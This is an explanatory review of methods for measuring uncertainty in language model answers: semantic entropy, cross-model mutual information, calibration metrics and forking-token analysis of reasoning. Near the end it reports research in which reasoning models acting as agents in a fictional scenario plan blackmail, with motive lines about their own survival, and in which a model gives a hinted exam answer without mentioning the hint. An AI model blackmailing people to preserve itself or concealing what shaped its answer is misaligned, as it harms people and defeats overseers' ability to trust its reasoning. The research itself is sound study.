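Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often the model gives each answer. If the model answers "Paris" 60% of the time, the share of "Paris" among ten samples has a standard error of 15 percentage points. An answer the model gives 10% of the time will be missing from 35% of sets of ten samples.

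Counting is easy when the answers are letters or numbers. With sentences, someone first has to decide which ones say the same thing.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning before measuring their spread. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, brought the method to a wide audience in *Nature*, building on work that one of them, Lorenz Kuhn, had published a year earlier. It has four steps:

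1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. A second language model judges this. The software compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to 1. If the token probabilities aren't available, count the answers instead.
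4. Compute the entropy over the groups, $-\sum_c P(c \mid x)\ln P(c \mid x)$.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers, of which six mean Paris, three mean Lyon and one means Nice. Counted by wording, each answer has a share of 0.1, and the entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). Counted by meaning, it is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

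If all ten had meant Paris, counting by wording would still give 2.30, while the semantic entropy would be zero.

Semantic entropy describes the question, so unlike agreement, it doesn't depend on which answer the chatbot shows the user. If that answer happened to be "Nice", the agreement would be 0.1 but the entropy would still be 0.90. Farquhar and colleagues avoided most such cases by generating a separate answer for grading. They used a temperature of 0.1, which nearly always favours the most likely wording.

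### How well it predicted errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method for errors they call confabulations, which are wrong and arbitrary, so a new random seed may produce a different answer. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

They tested six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge and biomedical questions, questions from Google searches, and school maths problems, with 400 test questions from each dataset. The models had to answer in a sentence and couldn't see the reference passages that some datasets include. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. The entropy of the same samples without grouping reached 0.691, so grouping added about 0.10.

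P(True), in which the model judges its own answer, reached 0.698. The comparison somewhat favored P(True), because the prompt included the sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples. A probe on the last hidden state reached 0.687, and did worse on datasets it wasn't trained on. Semantic entropy needs no training. The version that only counts answers did about as well as the one that uses token probabilities, which is useful for closed models that don't reveal those probabilities.

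To apply the method to longer text, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, and extracted 150 factual claims. A model then wrote questions that each claim would answer, because a regenerated sentence might be about the person's family instead of their job. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the researchers averaged the semantic entropy over the questions for each claim. This ranked true and false claims better than P(True) or asking the model directly whether a claim was likely to be true. But P(True) was slightly better at filtering once a fifth or more of the claims had been rejected.

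### Temperature, grouping and cost

The entropy depends on the sampling temperature. If each city in the example were a single token, the entropy would be zero at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5, 0.90 at 1 and 1.04 at 2. A threshold chosen at one temperature is therefore wrong at another, although the ranking of questions by entropy may change little.

Other sampling settings also affect which answers can appear. Farquhar and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, in their case 90%. An answer that starts with a token outside this group can't appear. They report that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details.

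Grouping errors can raise or lower the score. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, gave the full date, 1 October 1998, in some samples and only the year in others. The date entails the year but not vice versa, so the software put the two answers in separate groups and the model looked uncertain. An even split between the groups would have given an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though the answers didn't contradict each other. The missing day and month wouldn't matter to most users but might matter to someone checking a contract, so no single grouping rule suits every question.

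The order of the samples can also affect the entropy. Suppose the judge accepts that answer A matches B and that B matches C, but not that A matches C. If B comes first, all three end up in one group and the entropy is zero. If A comes first, C is compared only with A and starts its own group, which gives an entropy of 0.64.

*Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) avoids such all-or-nothing decisions. The method scores the similarity of every pair of answers, lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and uses a form of entropy with an adjustable weight on rare meanings. Li and Du report more stable estimates on short factual answers, particularly with few samples. However, users have to choose some extra settings, such as the number of groups.

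Sampling takes most of the computation. Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, though a server can produce them in parallel. Grouping them takes 18 entailment judgments if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ, but a small model can make these judgments with little computation.

### Mistakes the model repeats

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an agreement of 1 and a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from the method's scope. They mention causes including misconceptions in the training data and systematic failures of reasoning.

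They don't measure how common these errors are, but they argue that arbitrary errors must be a major category, because a probe can in principle detect any kind of error but did worse than semantic entropy. This is weak evidence, since the probe was a simple classifier and may have been a poor one.

Kalai and colleagues' two-answer check, described earlier, gives a rough rate of repeated errors. About a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed the check, as did two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5. More samples would have caught some of these, because a wrong answer that a model gives 60% of the time will often appear twice in a row. Claude had also abstained more often before the check, so it had probably dropped many of its less certain answers. Even so, the figures suggest that repeated errors are a large part of the errors that remain.

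In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) show that when a question has exactly one right answer, high entropy in the model's answers guarantees a substantial error. They measure the error as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer. In the Paris example, no answer has a probability above 0.6, so the right one can't either, and the error is at least 0.51.

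Low entropy guarantees nothing about a single question. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.95, the error is 0.05 if that answer is right and at least 3.0 if it is wrong. Tomov and colleagues can only limit how often the bad case occurs. Let $\bar L$ be the model's average error over all questions and $s$ the share of questions on which it is at least 95% sure. Then the share of those confident answers that are wrong is at most

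$$\frac{\bar L}{3.0\,s}.$$

With $\bar L = 0.5$ and $s = 0.8$, at most 21% of the confident answers are wrong. With $\bar L = 2$, the limit is 83%. Determining which limit applies requires graded questions, and more samples from the same model cannot replace them.

Comparing answers from different models is more promising. Tomov and colleagues combined three models from different families and measured mutual information, which is the entropy of their pooled answers minus the average entropy of each model's own answers. If one model always outputs Sydney and the other two always output Canberra, each model's entropy is zero, but the mutual information is 0.64 nats. On TriviaQA with instruction-tuned models, mutual information scored 0.87 at ranking questions by error, where 0.5 is chance, while semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.84. The method still misses any mistake that all the models share,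 and models trained on much the same web pages probably share many.

### Questions with several right answers

The opposite failure occurs when a question has several right answers and a model's responses vary between them. People with type 1 diabetes lack insulin, and an accurate model should give that answer every time. But "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several reasonable answers, including metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors. A model that varies between these will have high semantic entropy, even though it may be accurate on the subject.

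Tomov and colleagues describe this with two distributions. Let $p^*$ be the true distribution of answers and $p$ the model's. The total uncertainty is then

$$\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{from the question}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{from the model}}.$$

$H(p^*)$ is the entropy of the true answers, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution $p$ is from the true distribution $p^*$. Existing measures use only $p$. Tomov and colleagues prove that no such measure can separate the entropy from the divergence, because for any $p$ there is one true distribution that makes the model's error zero and another that makes it large.

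For example, a model might answer "heat", "fuel" and "oxygen" a third of the time each. If the question was to name one component of the fire triangle, this distribution is almost exactly right. If the question has only one right answer, the same distribution has an error of $\ln 3 = 1.10$. An observer who sees only the answers can't tell these cases apart.

To test existing measures, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known $p^*$. They took questions with several answers from the datasets MAQA and AmbigQA, and estimated each answer's share by counting how often it is mentioned in English Wikipedia together with the question's subject. For a question about a princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 mentions of Elsa and 91 of Anna, so $p^*$ is 0.67 for Elsa and 0.33 for Anna. Counts from another large collection of text gave similar distributions.

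The table shows how well four measures ranked questions by the model's error, across six models. Iterative prompting is designed for questions with several answers. It checks how easily an answer suggested in the prompt sways the model.

| | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
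| Probe (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information, three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

All four performed close to chance on at least one of the ambiguous datasets. On the most ambiguous questions, many measures ranked the models' errors in the wrong order, so an answer with higher entropy was more likely to be correct.

These results depend on an unusual definition of error. Suppose a model asked for a component of the fire triangle names heat 98% of the time, and fuel and oxygen 1% each. Every answer is right and would satisfy someone who wanted one component, but the KL divergence is 1.9 because the model rarely names the other two. A model that named Anna as often as Elsa would also be slightly wrong by this standard, only because Wikipedia mentions Elsa more. The experiment shows that entropy doesn't measure how well a model knows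 the whole range of answers, but not how well entropy would predict whether a single answer is acceptable.

The proof is more reliable because it doesn't depend on Wikipedia counts. A user who sets a threshold on semantic entropy will refuse some questions because they have many good answers, and others because the model doesn't know the answer.

When a question has several answers only because it is vague, clarifying it can show how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from the vagueness and how much from missing knowledge. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) proposes generating several clarified versions of a question and comparing the answers. Asked for the capital of Georgia, a model might answer Tbilisi half the time and Atlanta the other half, for an entropy of 0.69. If it always answers Tbilisi when the question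 specifies the country and Atlanta when it specifies the US state, all of that entropy came from the vague question. If its answers still vary after the clarification, some of the entropy came from missing knowledge. This method can't help with the diabetes question, where even a fully specified case may leave several acceptable drugs.

### Questions with a known probability

Some questions have one right answer that nobody could be sure of from the information given. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial cases of this kind in which the exact probability is known. The cases cover peer review, company defaults and an AI worker suspected of leaking a secret letter. For each case, the model reads a short memo that leaves out some of the factors that determined the outcome.

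The leak is the easiest to work through. Half of the workers hide a secret letter at a certain place in a file name, and the others fill that place at random. Suppose the memo reveals that the secret letter is between a and h, and the letter in the file name is an h. A leaking worker's letter always falls in that range, while an innocent worker's does so 8 times in 26. The probability of a leak is therefore

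$$\frac{1}{1 + 8/26} = 0.765.$$

The memo doesn't say where in the file name to look, so a model has to learn this from examples.

Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 memos with their outcomes, then asked for probabilities on new memos. GPT-5.6 Terra was closest to the true probabilities on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was closest on the other two tasks. More examples didn't always help. On peer review, GPT-5.6 Luna's average KL divergence rose from 0.20 with no examples to 0.41 with fifty. For scale, reporting 55% when the true probability is 24% gives a divergence of 0.20.

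These tests use stated probabilities, but the leak also shows a limit of repeated answers. A model that had inferred the rule perfectly could answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is more likely to be right. Its agreement would then be 1, although "yes" would be right only 76.5% of the time. Agreement would match that probability only if the model answered "yes" 76.5% of the time, which would make it wrong more often. For forecasts and diagnoses, asking for a probability therefore makes more sense than counting yes-or-no answers.

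Researchers can also use known probabilities to check the metrics. Dai and colleagues calculated the calibration error of the true probabilities themselves, using a strict version that takes the worst gap over dozens of groups of cases. The result should have been zero, but it was positive at every sample size they tried, because random gaps in either direction count as error. Ordinary ECE has the same bias. If 100 answers each have a 70% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 0.7, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 3.7 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Small differences in ECE between two measures may therefore be due to chance.

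### One answer against many

Ou and colleagues compared 21 uncertainty measures on trivia, school maths and programming. They used Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, plus the much larger DeepSeek-V3 for measures that need only the generated text. They ran most tests twice, once with the model answering immediately and once with it writing out its reasoning first.

The table gives AUROC and then ECE for five of the measures on TriviaQA. Three use a single answer, and the other two, semantic entropy and Deg, use repeated answers. Deg is based on the average similarity between pairs of answers. If each pair counted as either identical or completely different, 46% of the pairs in the Paris example would match (counting each answer as matching itself), giving an uncertainty of 0.54.

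| | Qwen3-4B, immediate | Qwen3-4B, reasoning | Llama-3.2-3B, immediate | Llama-3.2-3B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.85 / 0.22 | 0.65 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.48 |
| P(True) | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.14 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 / 0.20 | 0.74 / 0.29 | 0.52 / 0.44 | 0.55 / 0.09 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 / 0.51 | 0.86 / 0.08 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.83 / 0.16 |
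| Deg | 0.76 / 0.38 | 0.88 / 0.13 | 0.84 / 0.19 | 0.86 / 0.05 |

When Qwen answered immediately, the probability of its answer was a better guide than semantic entropy and took a fraction of the computation. When Qwen reasoned first, repeated answers were a far better guide. With Llama, repeated answers were better both with and without reasoning, and P(True) was no better than chance. Anyone choosing a measure should therefore test it on the model and prompt they plan to use.

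The best measure also depends on whether it is judged by ranking or calibration. For Qwen's immediate answers, P(True) had the best AUROC in the table and the worst ECE, while stated confidence had the worst AUROC and the best ECE. After reasoning, Llama's stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.09 but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

An ECE as high as 0.5 is often weak evidence about the underlying measure. Calculating an ECE for an entropy requires converting the entropy to a scale from 0 to 1, and a different conversion would give a different ECE. A measure that gives nearly every answer a confidence score close to 1 will have an ECE close to the model's error rate, which is high for a small model on hard trivia.

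A low ECE can be just as misleading. On Qwen3-4B's programs, one token-based measure had an AUROC of exactly 0.50 and a Brier score of exactly 0.25, as it would if it scored every program 0.5. Its ECE was 0.17, lower than the 0.39 for semantic entropy and the 0.40 for P(True).

Deg and a closely related measure, EigV, had the best average rank across the seven metrics that Ou and colleagues used. EigV estimates how many distinct meanings the answers contain without sorting them into strict groups. Both measures did better than semantic entropy on maths after reasoning. For Qwen3-4B, Deg had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.73 for semantic entropy. Counting the groups without weighting them by token probabilities gave 0.86, which suggests that the grouping worked and that the weighting lowered semantic entropy's score. Long reasoning makes token probabilities noisy, so counting answers may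 work better in those cases even when the probabilities are available.

The BSDetector measure combines agreement among repeated answers with the model's judgment of its own answer. On these maths problems, it did better than both Deg and semantic entropy for all four small models, reaching 0.93 for Qwen3-4B. On TriviaQA after reasoning, it did worse than both for all four models.

The results for DeepSeek-V3 are less encouraging. For immediate answers, Deg had an AUROC of 0.57 on TriviaQA, 0.68 on maths and 0.41 on programming. Ou and colleagues found that larger models had lower uncertainty, which they take as a sign of better calibration, but lower uncertainty can also come from consistent mistakes. A larger model makes fewer mistakes, and if it makes the remaining ones consistently, its repeated answers will look more certain and users will get fewer warnings. DeepSeek-V3's trivia results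 fit that explanation, though one model isn't enough to establish it.

### How grading changes the winner

Every AUROC also depends on which answers the researcher marks as right. Farquhar and colleagues compared their automatic grades with human ones, but warn that fixed reference answers don't capture the range of acceptable replies. A strict grader can lower every score, and its mistakes may also favour one measure over another.

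Suppose a model answers three questions. Its second answer is correct but long, so it has a low probability. A grader that requires an exact match with the reference marks it wrong.

| Answer | Probability of the whole answer | Agreement | Graded by meaning | Graded by exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 0.8 | 0.9 | right | right |
| Long and correct | 0.1 | 1.0 | right | wrong |
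| Short and incorrect | 0.5 | 0.4 | wrong | wrong |

Agreement has an AUROC of 1 and probability has 0.5 when answers are graded by meaning. Grading by exact match reverses these values. The probability score does better under exact match because it and the grader both penalise long answers, not because it has become better at detecting errors.

Grading by meaning can introduce its own bias when the same language model groups the samples and grades the answers. That model may treat a year and a full date as different in both steps, so the model being tested looks uncertain and its correct answer is marked wrong. Semantic entropy then appears to have predicted an error when the only mistake was in the grading. Having people grade a sample of the answers would expose this bias, particularly among the answers on which two measures disagree most.

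## Where in a response the answer is decided

Asking a model the same question several times shows how much its replies disagree, but not where in a reply the disagreement begins. When a model writes out its reasoning, either of two answers may be likely up to a certain word, and only one of them after it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches a point where it writes one token with a probability of 54% and another with a probability of 46%. After the 54% token, 95% of its continuations end in answer X and the rest in Y. After the 46% token, 90% end in Y and the rest in X. Before the choice, the chance of ending in X is

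$$0.54 \times 0.95 + 0.46 \times 0.10 = 0.56.$$

Once the model has written the 54% token, the chance that it answers X is 95%. By the last token, that chance is nearly 100%, as is usual after written reasoning. In a reply that ends in Y, the probability of Y is just as high by the last token, although 56% of all replies end in X and 44% in Y. Confidence measured at the end, including a percentage that the model states after its answer, mostly reflects how well the answer follows from the preceding reasoning. It is a poor measure of whether the model would reason the same way again.

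Bigelow and colleagues call a token a "forking token" if replacing it with a likely alternative leads to very different final answers. The alternative has to be likely because an unlikely word could change the course of almost any story. Continuing "Billy woke up in a" with "coconut" would do this, but a model would hardly ever write that. Bigelow and colleagues expected most tokens to affect only the wording and a few to decide the outcome. To find those few, they restarted responses from every token.

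### Forking Paths Analysis

The method starts from a single response, the base path, which the researchers generated by greedy decoding in their experiments. At each position, they list up to ten tokens to which the model gave a probability of at least 5%. They append each token to the preceding text and have the model finish the response 30 times. A second model then extracts the final answers.

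For a token $w$ at position $t$, let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of answers among its continuations. Weighting these by the tokens' probabilities gives the outcome distribution at that position:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x^*_{<t})\; o_{t,w},$$

where $x^*_{<t}$ is the base path up to that point. In the example above, $o_t$ is 56% X and 44% Y at the choice, and 95% X at the next position. (The preprint also describes weighting each continuation by its own probability. Continuations sampled at temperature 1 already turn up in proportion to their probability, so a plain count is the right estimate.)

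It follows from this formula that a single token can shift the outcome only so far. If the base path's token has probability $p$, then writing it changes the outcome distribution by

$$o_{t,\text{written}} - o_t = (1-p)\,(o_{t,\text{written}} - o_{t,\text{others}}).$$

In the example, this is 0.46 × (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.39 for answer X. A token with a probability of 99% can't change any answer's share by more than one percentage point, however important it looks.

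A response of 150 tokens has 150 outcome distributions. To find sudden changes automatically, Bigelow and colleagues reduced each distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the first token. They then fitted a change-point model, which splits the series into segments, fits a straight line to each, and estimates the probability of a break at each token. A response counted as having a change point if, under the model, at least one break was about nine times as probable as none.

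Reducing each distribution to its distance from the starting point can hide a change. If three answers start out equally likely, certainty in A and certainty in B are both at a distance of 0.82, so switching from A to B would not change the distance. The change-point software also tended to find breaks in responses where the distance barely changed, because it rescaled tiny fluctuations. The researchers reduced these false alarms by manually tuning a noise setting and adding a little random noise to the data.

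An alternative with a probability of 10% can lead to a completely different answer and still shift the outcome distribution by at most ten points, so the change-point model may miss it. A separate survival analysis counts such alternatives. The hazard $h(t)$ is the total probability of the tokens at position $t$ whose outcome distributions are far from that of the base path's token. In their main results, "far" means a distance above 0.6, which for two answers is a shift of about 42 points. The chance of getting through the whole response without picking any of these tokens should then be

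$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t} \bigl(1 - h(t')\bigr).$$

The preprint instead gives the formula as 1 minus the product of the hazards. With hazards of 0.1 and 0.2, the standard formula gives 0.90 and then 0.72, while the printed one gives 0.90 and then 0.98. *Survival Analysis*, a statistics chapter, explains that a survival function starts at 1 and falls over time, so it can't rise from 0.90 to 0.98. The curves that Bigelow and colleagues plot do fall, and their average final values lie between 0.13 and 0.33. The printed formula could produce such values only if nearly every token had a hazard close to 1, so it is probably a misprint. Without a corrected formula, the survival figures are weaker evidence than the change points.

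Survival describes a response that follows the base path word for word up to each hazard, which sampled responses rarely do. The average survival of 0.20 on CoinFlip, a simple task about tracking a coin, therefore doesn't mean that 80% of replies would end in a different answer. Most outcome distributions on that task stayed the same from start to finish.

### Forks in GPT-3.5's responses

Bigelow and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks with 30 questions each. Analysing one response took about a million tokens and cost about $2.

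| Task | What the model has to do | Responses with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two endings | 7% |
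| CoinFlip | Say whether a coin is still heads up | 0% |

The average over the seven tasks is about 29%. Most of the responses without a change point favoured a single answer throughout. Each percentage is based on 30 questions, so its margin of error is up to 18 points. LastLetter still clearly differs from CoinFlip, but the gap between MMLU and GSM8K could be due to chance.

One HotpotQA question required identifying an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was also the leading answer for the first 33 tokens of the base path. At token 34, where the model named the actress, it wrote "Mia", and the outcome distribution abruptly concentrated on Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. The model later placed her in a film she never appeared in, but the answer was already settled by then. When "Robin" replaced "Mia", the continuations led to completely different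 answers.

Bigelow and colleagues compared three ordinary confidence measures on this question. When they sampled 300 complete responses, Robin Tunney was the most common answer. When they added "Therefore, the answer is" to the end of the base path, the model gave Mia Sara a probability of nearly 100%, and its stated confidence was about as high. At the first token, its confidence in any one answer was only about 40%. A user who saw the greedy response would have read a wrong answer that appeared nearly certain, even though the model's most common answer was right.

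In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, the two forks came at less obvious places, opening brackets that introduced details the solution didn't need. One bracket led mostly to an answer of $3,528, while an alternative token in its place led mostly to $504. The correct answer, 21, had been the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through. The published abstract of Bigelow and colleagues gives another surprising example, a space in place of a colon.

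Many change points are easier to explain. On LastLetter, the outcome distribution often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the final answer and then collapsed, which only means that the answer wasn't settled earlier. A physics question from MMLU followed much the same pattern. The model had written an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct value, but then wrote 9.8. It had given the token "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, so the uncertainty was visible without restarting the generation. Hidden forks like "Mia" are the main problem for measures taken at the end of a response, and the 63% for LastLetter probably overstates how common they are.

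Bigelow and colleagues also checked whether forking tokens were simply unlikely words. They found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the chance of a change point there, and many of the clearest change points fell on high-probability tokens. A token with a probability near 1 can hardly shift the outcome, so a likely explanation is that a shift caused by one token appears only at the next position. For example, "Sara" is almost certain after "Mia", so a change-point model could easily place the break at "Sara" even if "Mia" caused the shift.

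### Real forks and sampling noise

Thirty continuations give a noisy estimate. If two answers each have a 50% chance, the standard error is 9 percentage points for each estimated share and 13 for the difference between neighbouring positions. The plotted outcome distribution will therefore fluctuate even along a stretch of text that doesn't affect the answer.

In *Forking Fast*, published in August 2026, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues measured how much of the movement is of this kind. They analysed responses to 100 MMLU questions from two open models with 8 billion parameters each, restarting Llama 3 at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model at every sentence. They generated 200 continuations for each alternative, which used 1.77 billion tokens. For two questions, they generated up to 1,000 continuations.

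With more continuations, most of the fluctuation disappeared. The outcome distributions became nearly flat or drifted slowly, with a few sharp changes between the flat stretches. Differences between separate batches of continuations from the same position shrank in proportion to the square root of the batch size, as expected if the noise comes only from random sampling.

That result doesn't by itself show that the underlying curve is smooth, because larger independent samples would agree more closely even if the true outcome distribution jumped at every token. Averaging neighbouring positions gives better evidence. It brought estimates based on few continuations closer to the 200-continuation reference, which it wouldn't have done if real jumps were everywhere.

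Most of the sharp forks were real. In 21 questions, the total variation distance between the outcome distributions at neighbouring positions exceeded 0.20. If a question has two possible answers, this means each answer's share changed by more than 20 percentage points. With 200 continuations per position, the difference between neighbours has a standard error of at most about 5 points for such a question, so chance would rarely produce a change that large. Smaller forks are less certain. The lowest threshold was 0.10, only twice the standard error, and chance alone will sometimes produce a larger change in a response with a hundred or more positions.

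Because most stretches are flat, neighbouring positions contain much of the same information. *Forking Fast* uses this to sample fewer continuations. Its statistical model first looks for breaks, then averages the counts within each segment, giving nearby positions more weight. The table shows the factor by which the number of continuations would have to increase for the raw counts to match the model's accuracy.

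| Continuations per alternative | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

The savings are largest when the data are poorest, and they come mainly from the flat stretches. Near forks, smoothing helped only when the change was moderate. The gain vanished for changes above 0.15, and above 0.20 the smoothed estimate was slightly worse than the raw one. Skipping positions also blurred the forks. With 30 continuations, the average error near forks rose from 0.07 when the researchers restarted Llama at every fourth token to 0.16 at every sixteenth, where the method in effect missed the fork. The method can therefore draw the overall curve with little computation, but it is less reliable for studying the biggest changes in it.

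Its error bars are also too narrow. Intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 48% to 64% of the time on the questions used to develop the method. Bigelow, Zur and colleagues recommend using the estimates without the intervals. Checking whether a particular jump is real would require sampling more continuations on either side of it.

An AI agent called Silico carried out this research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The work also uncovered a bug in the ruptures library, which can replace a user's chosen formula for detecting change points with its default one without warning. The bug substantially changed the number of change points the library found.

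### Sentences instead of tokens

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer, so restarting at every token takes a great deal of computation. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) restarted at every sentence instead. They chose ten competition maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations for each sentence would take about 30 million tokens per response if the continuations were as long as the text they replaced.

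A restarted response often begins with the same idea in other words, which reveals little about what the original sentence contributed. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the continuations whose first sentence had a different meaning from the original, as judged by a text-similarity score. The importance of a sentence $s$ is then

$$\text{KL}\bigl(\text{answers without } s \;\|\; \text{answers with } s\bigr).$$

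In the example with X and Y, replacing a sentence that gives X a 95% chance with one that gives it 10% would yield an importance of 2.4.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer most. Calculation sentences were the most common kind but had less influence. Once the model has chosen a method, the arithmetic usually follows from it.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's reasoning first pointed toward 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of a correct answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal and then to binary.

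Earlier studies had often looked for important steps by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer immediately. This missed the change at sentence 13, presumably because the model had chosen a better method but not yet calculated anything with it. Resampling measures which answers the model is likely to reach if it continues, and in the middle of a long calculation these can differ greatly from the answer it would give if interrupted.

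These results come from problems where the model's answer was known to vary, so they can't show how often an ordinary response has a turning point. A sentence may also matter a great deal and still score low if the model would have written something equivalent a little later without it.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by removing a sentence's content again whenever it reappeared. They counted how many removals it took until the content stopped reappearing, then measured how the answers changed without it. They used this method in a fictional scenario where a model acting as an agent can blackmail someone. For each of four reasoning models, they took 20 responses that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence.

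Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail influenced the outcome more than sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The motive-like sentences were the easiest to get rid of, and removing them barely affected the outcome. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003. With two possible outcomes, 0.002 is about the difference between a 50% and a 53% chance. Someone who read only one response might well have wrongly blamed these sentences for the blackmail.

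Sometimes no single sentence decides the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model exam questions with a misleading hint, such as a claim that a professor favoured option B. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a response that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the beginning of each response into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time, and let the model finish. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more of the reasoning, and the share usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence.

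A search for forks can easily miss gradual drift. If each of 30 sentences raised an answer's share by two points, the total shift would be 60 points. But with 100 continuations per sentence, estimates for neighbouring sentences can differ by around 7 points by chance, so no single sentence would stand out. Bigelow and colleagues saw similar drift in GPT-3.5's stories, much more often than in the other tasks. The idea of one decisive token fits the Mia Sara case well, but it doesn't fit every response that could have ended differently.

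### Finding forks without restarting everywhere

The next-token distribution can help find forks, the places where the choice of token changes the answer, and reading it takes almost no extra compute. A token can change the answer only if the model might have written a different one, so the distribution at a fork must have some spread. Spread alone isn't enough, because the alternatives may be different ways of saying the same thing.

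*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) illustrates the problem with one response to a competition maths problem. The researchers estimated the chance of a correct answer at 128 line breaks and used several methods to choose ten places each to restart. A method based on token probabilities put six of its ten restarts in a stretch where every continuation was already correct. An alternative method inserted "So the final answer is" at each line break to find where the model's immediate answer changed. Its ten restarts captured changes in the chance of a correct answer that added up to 1.56, compared with 0.44 for the token-probability method.

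The response had eight changes of at least 0.25, which add up to at least 2, so the better method still missed some of the change. The reference curve was also imprecise, because with 16 continuations at each line break, chance alone can produce differences of around 0.18 between neighbouring line breaks when the model is right half the time. But forced answers also did better in a wider comparison, where a method that tracked changes in the model's current answer matched the resampled curves best in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

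This can be true even though Bogdan and colleagues' forced answers missed a turning point, since a method may find most turning points and still miss one where the model changes its plan before it has a new answer. Errors also matter less in the new method, which only decides where to restart responses during training, while the restarted responses determine the reward. A badly placed restart wastes some computation, but a user who relied on the same signal for a warning would have no second check.

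*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) uses suspected forks to improve answers. The method generates a greedy response, uses the model's confidence in its top tokens to select several points, samples continuations from each, and takes a majority vote. All the continuations share the opening of the greedy response. If every selected point in the Mia Sara response came after token 34, the vote would almost certainly repeat the mistake, while a vote among responses sampled from the start would favour Robin Tunney.

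Reading the model's activations might make sampling unnecessary. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* on a small Llama model with 3 billion parameters. In one example, a seller makes a 10% profit by selling a book at 27.50, and the model has to work out the profit or loss at 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit. The model found the cost correctly but then wrote that it would calculate "the loss", and at that word the outcome distribution shifted from a 3% profit to a 3% loss.

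Zur and colleagues tried to steer the model back to the correct answer by adding a fixed vector to its activations. This worked fairly well before the word "loss" and hardly at all after it. The size of the effect correlated with the probability the model still assigned to the correct answer (0.57), which fits the idea that steering can change the answer only before it is decided.

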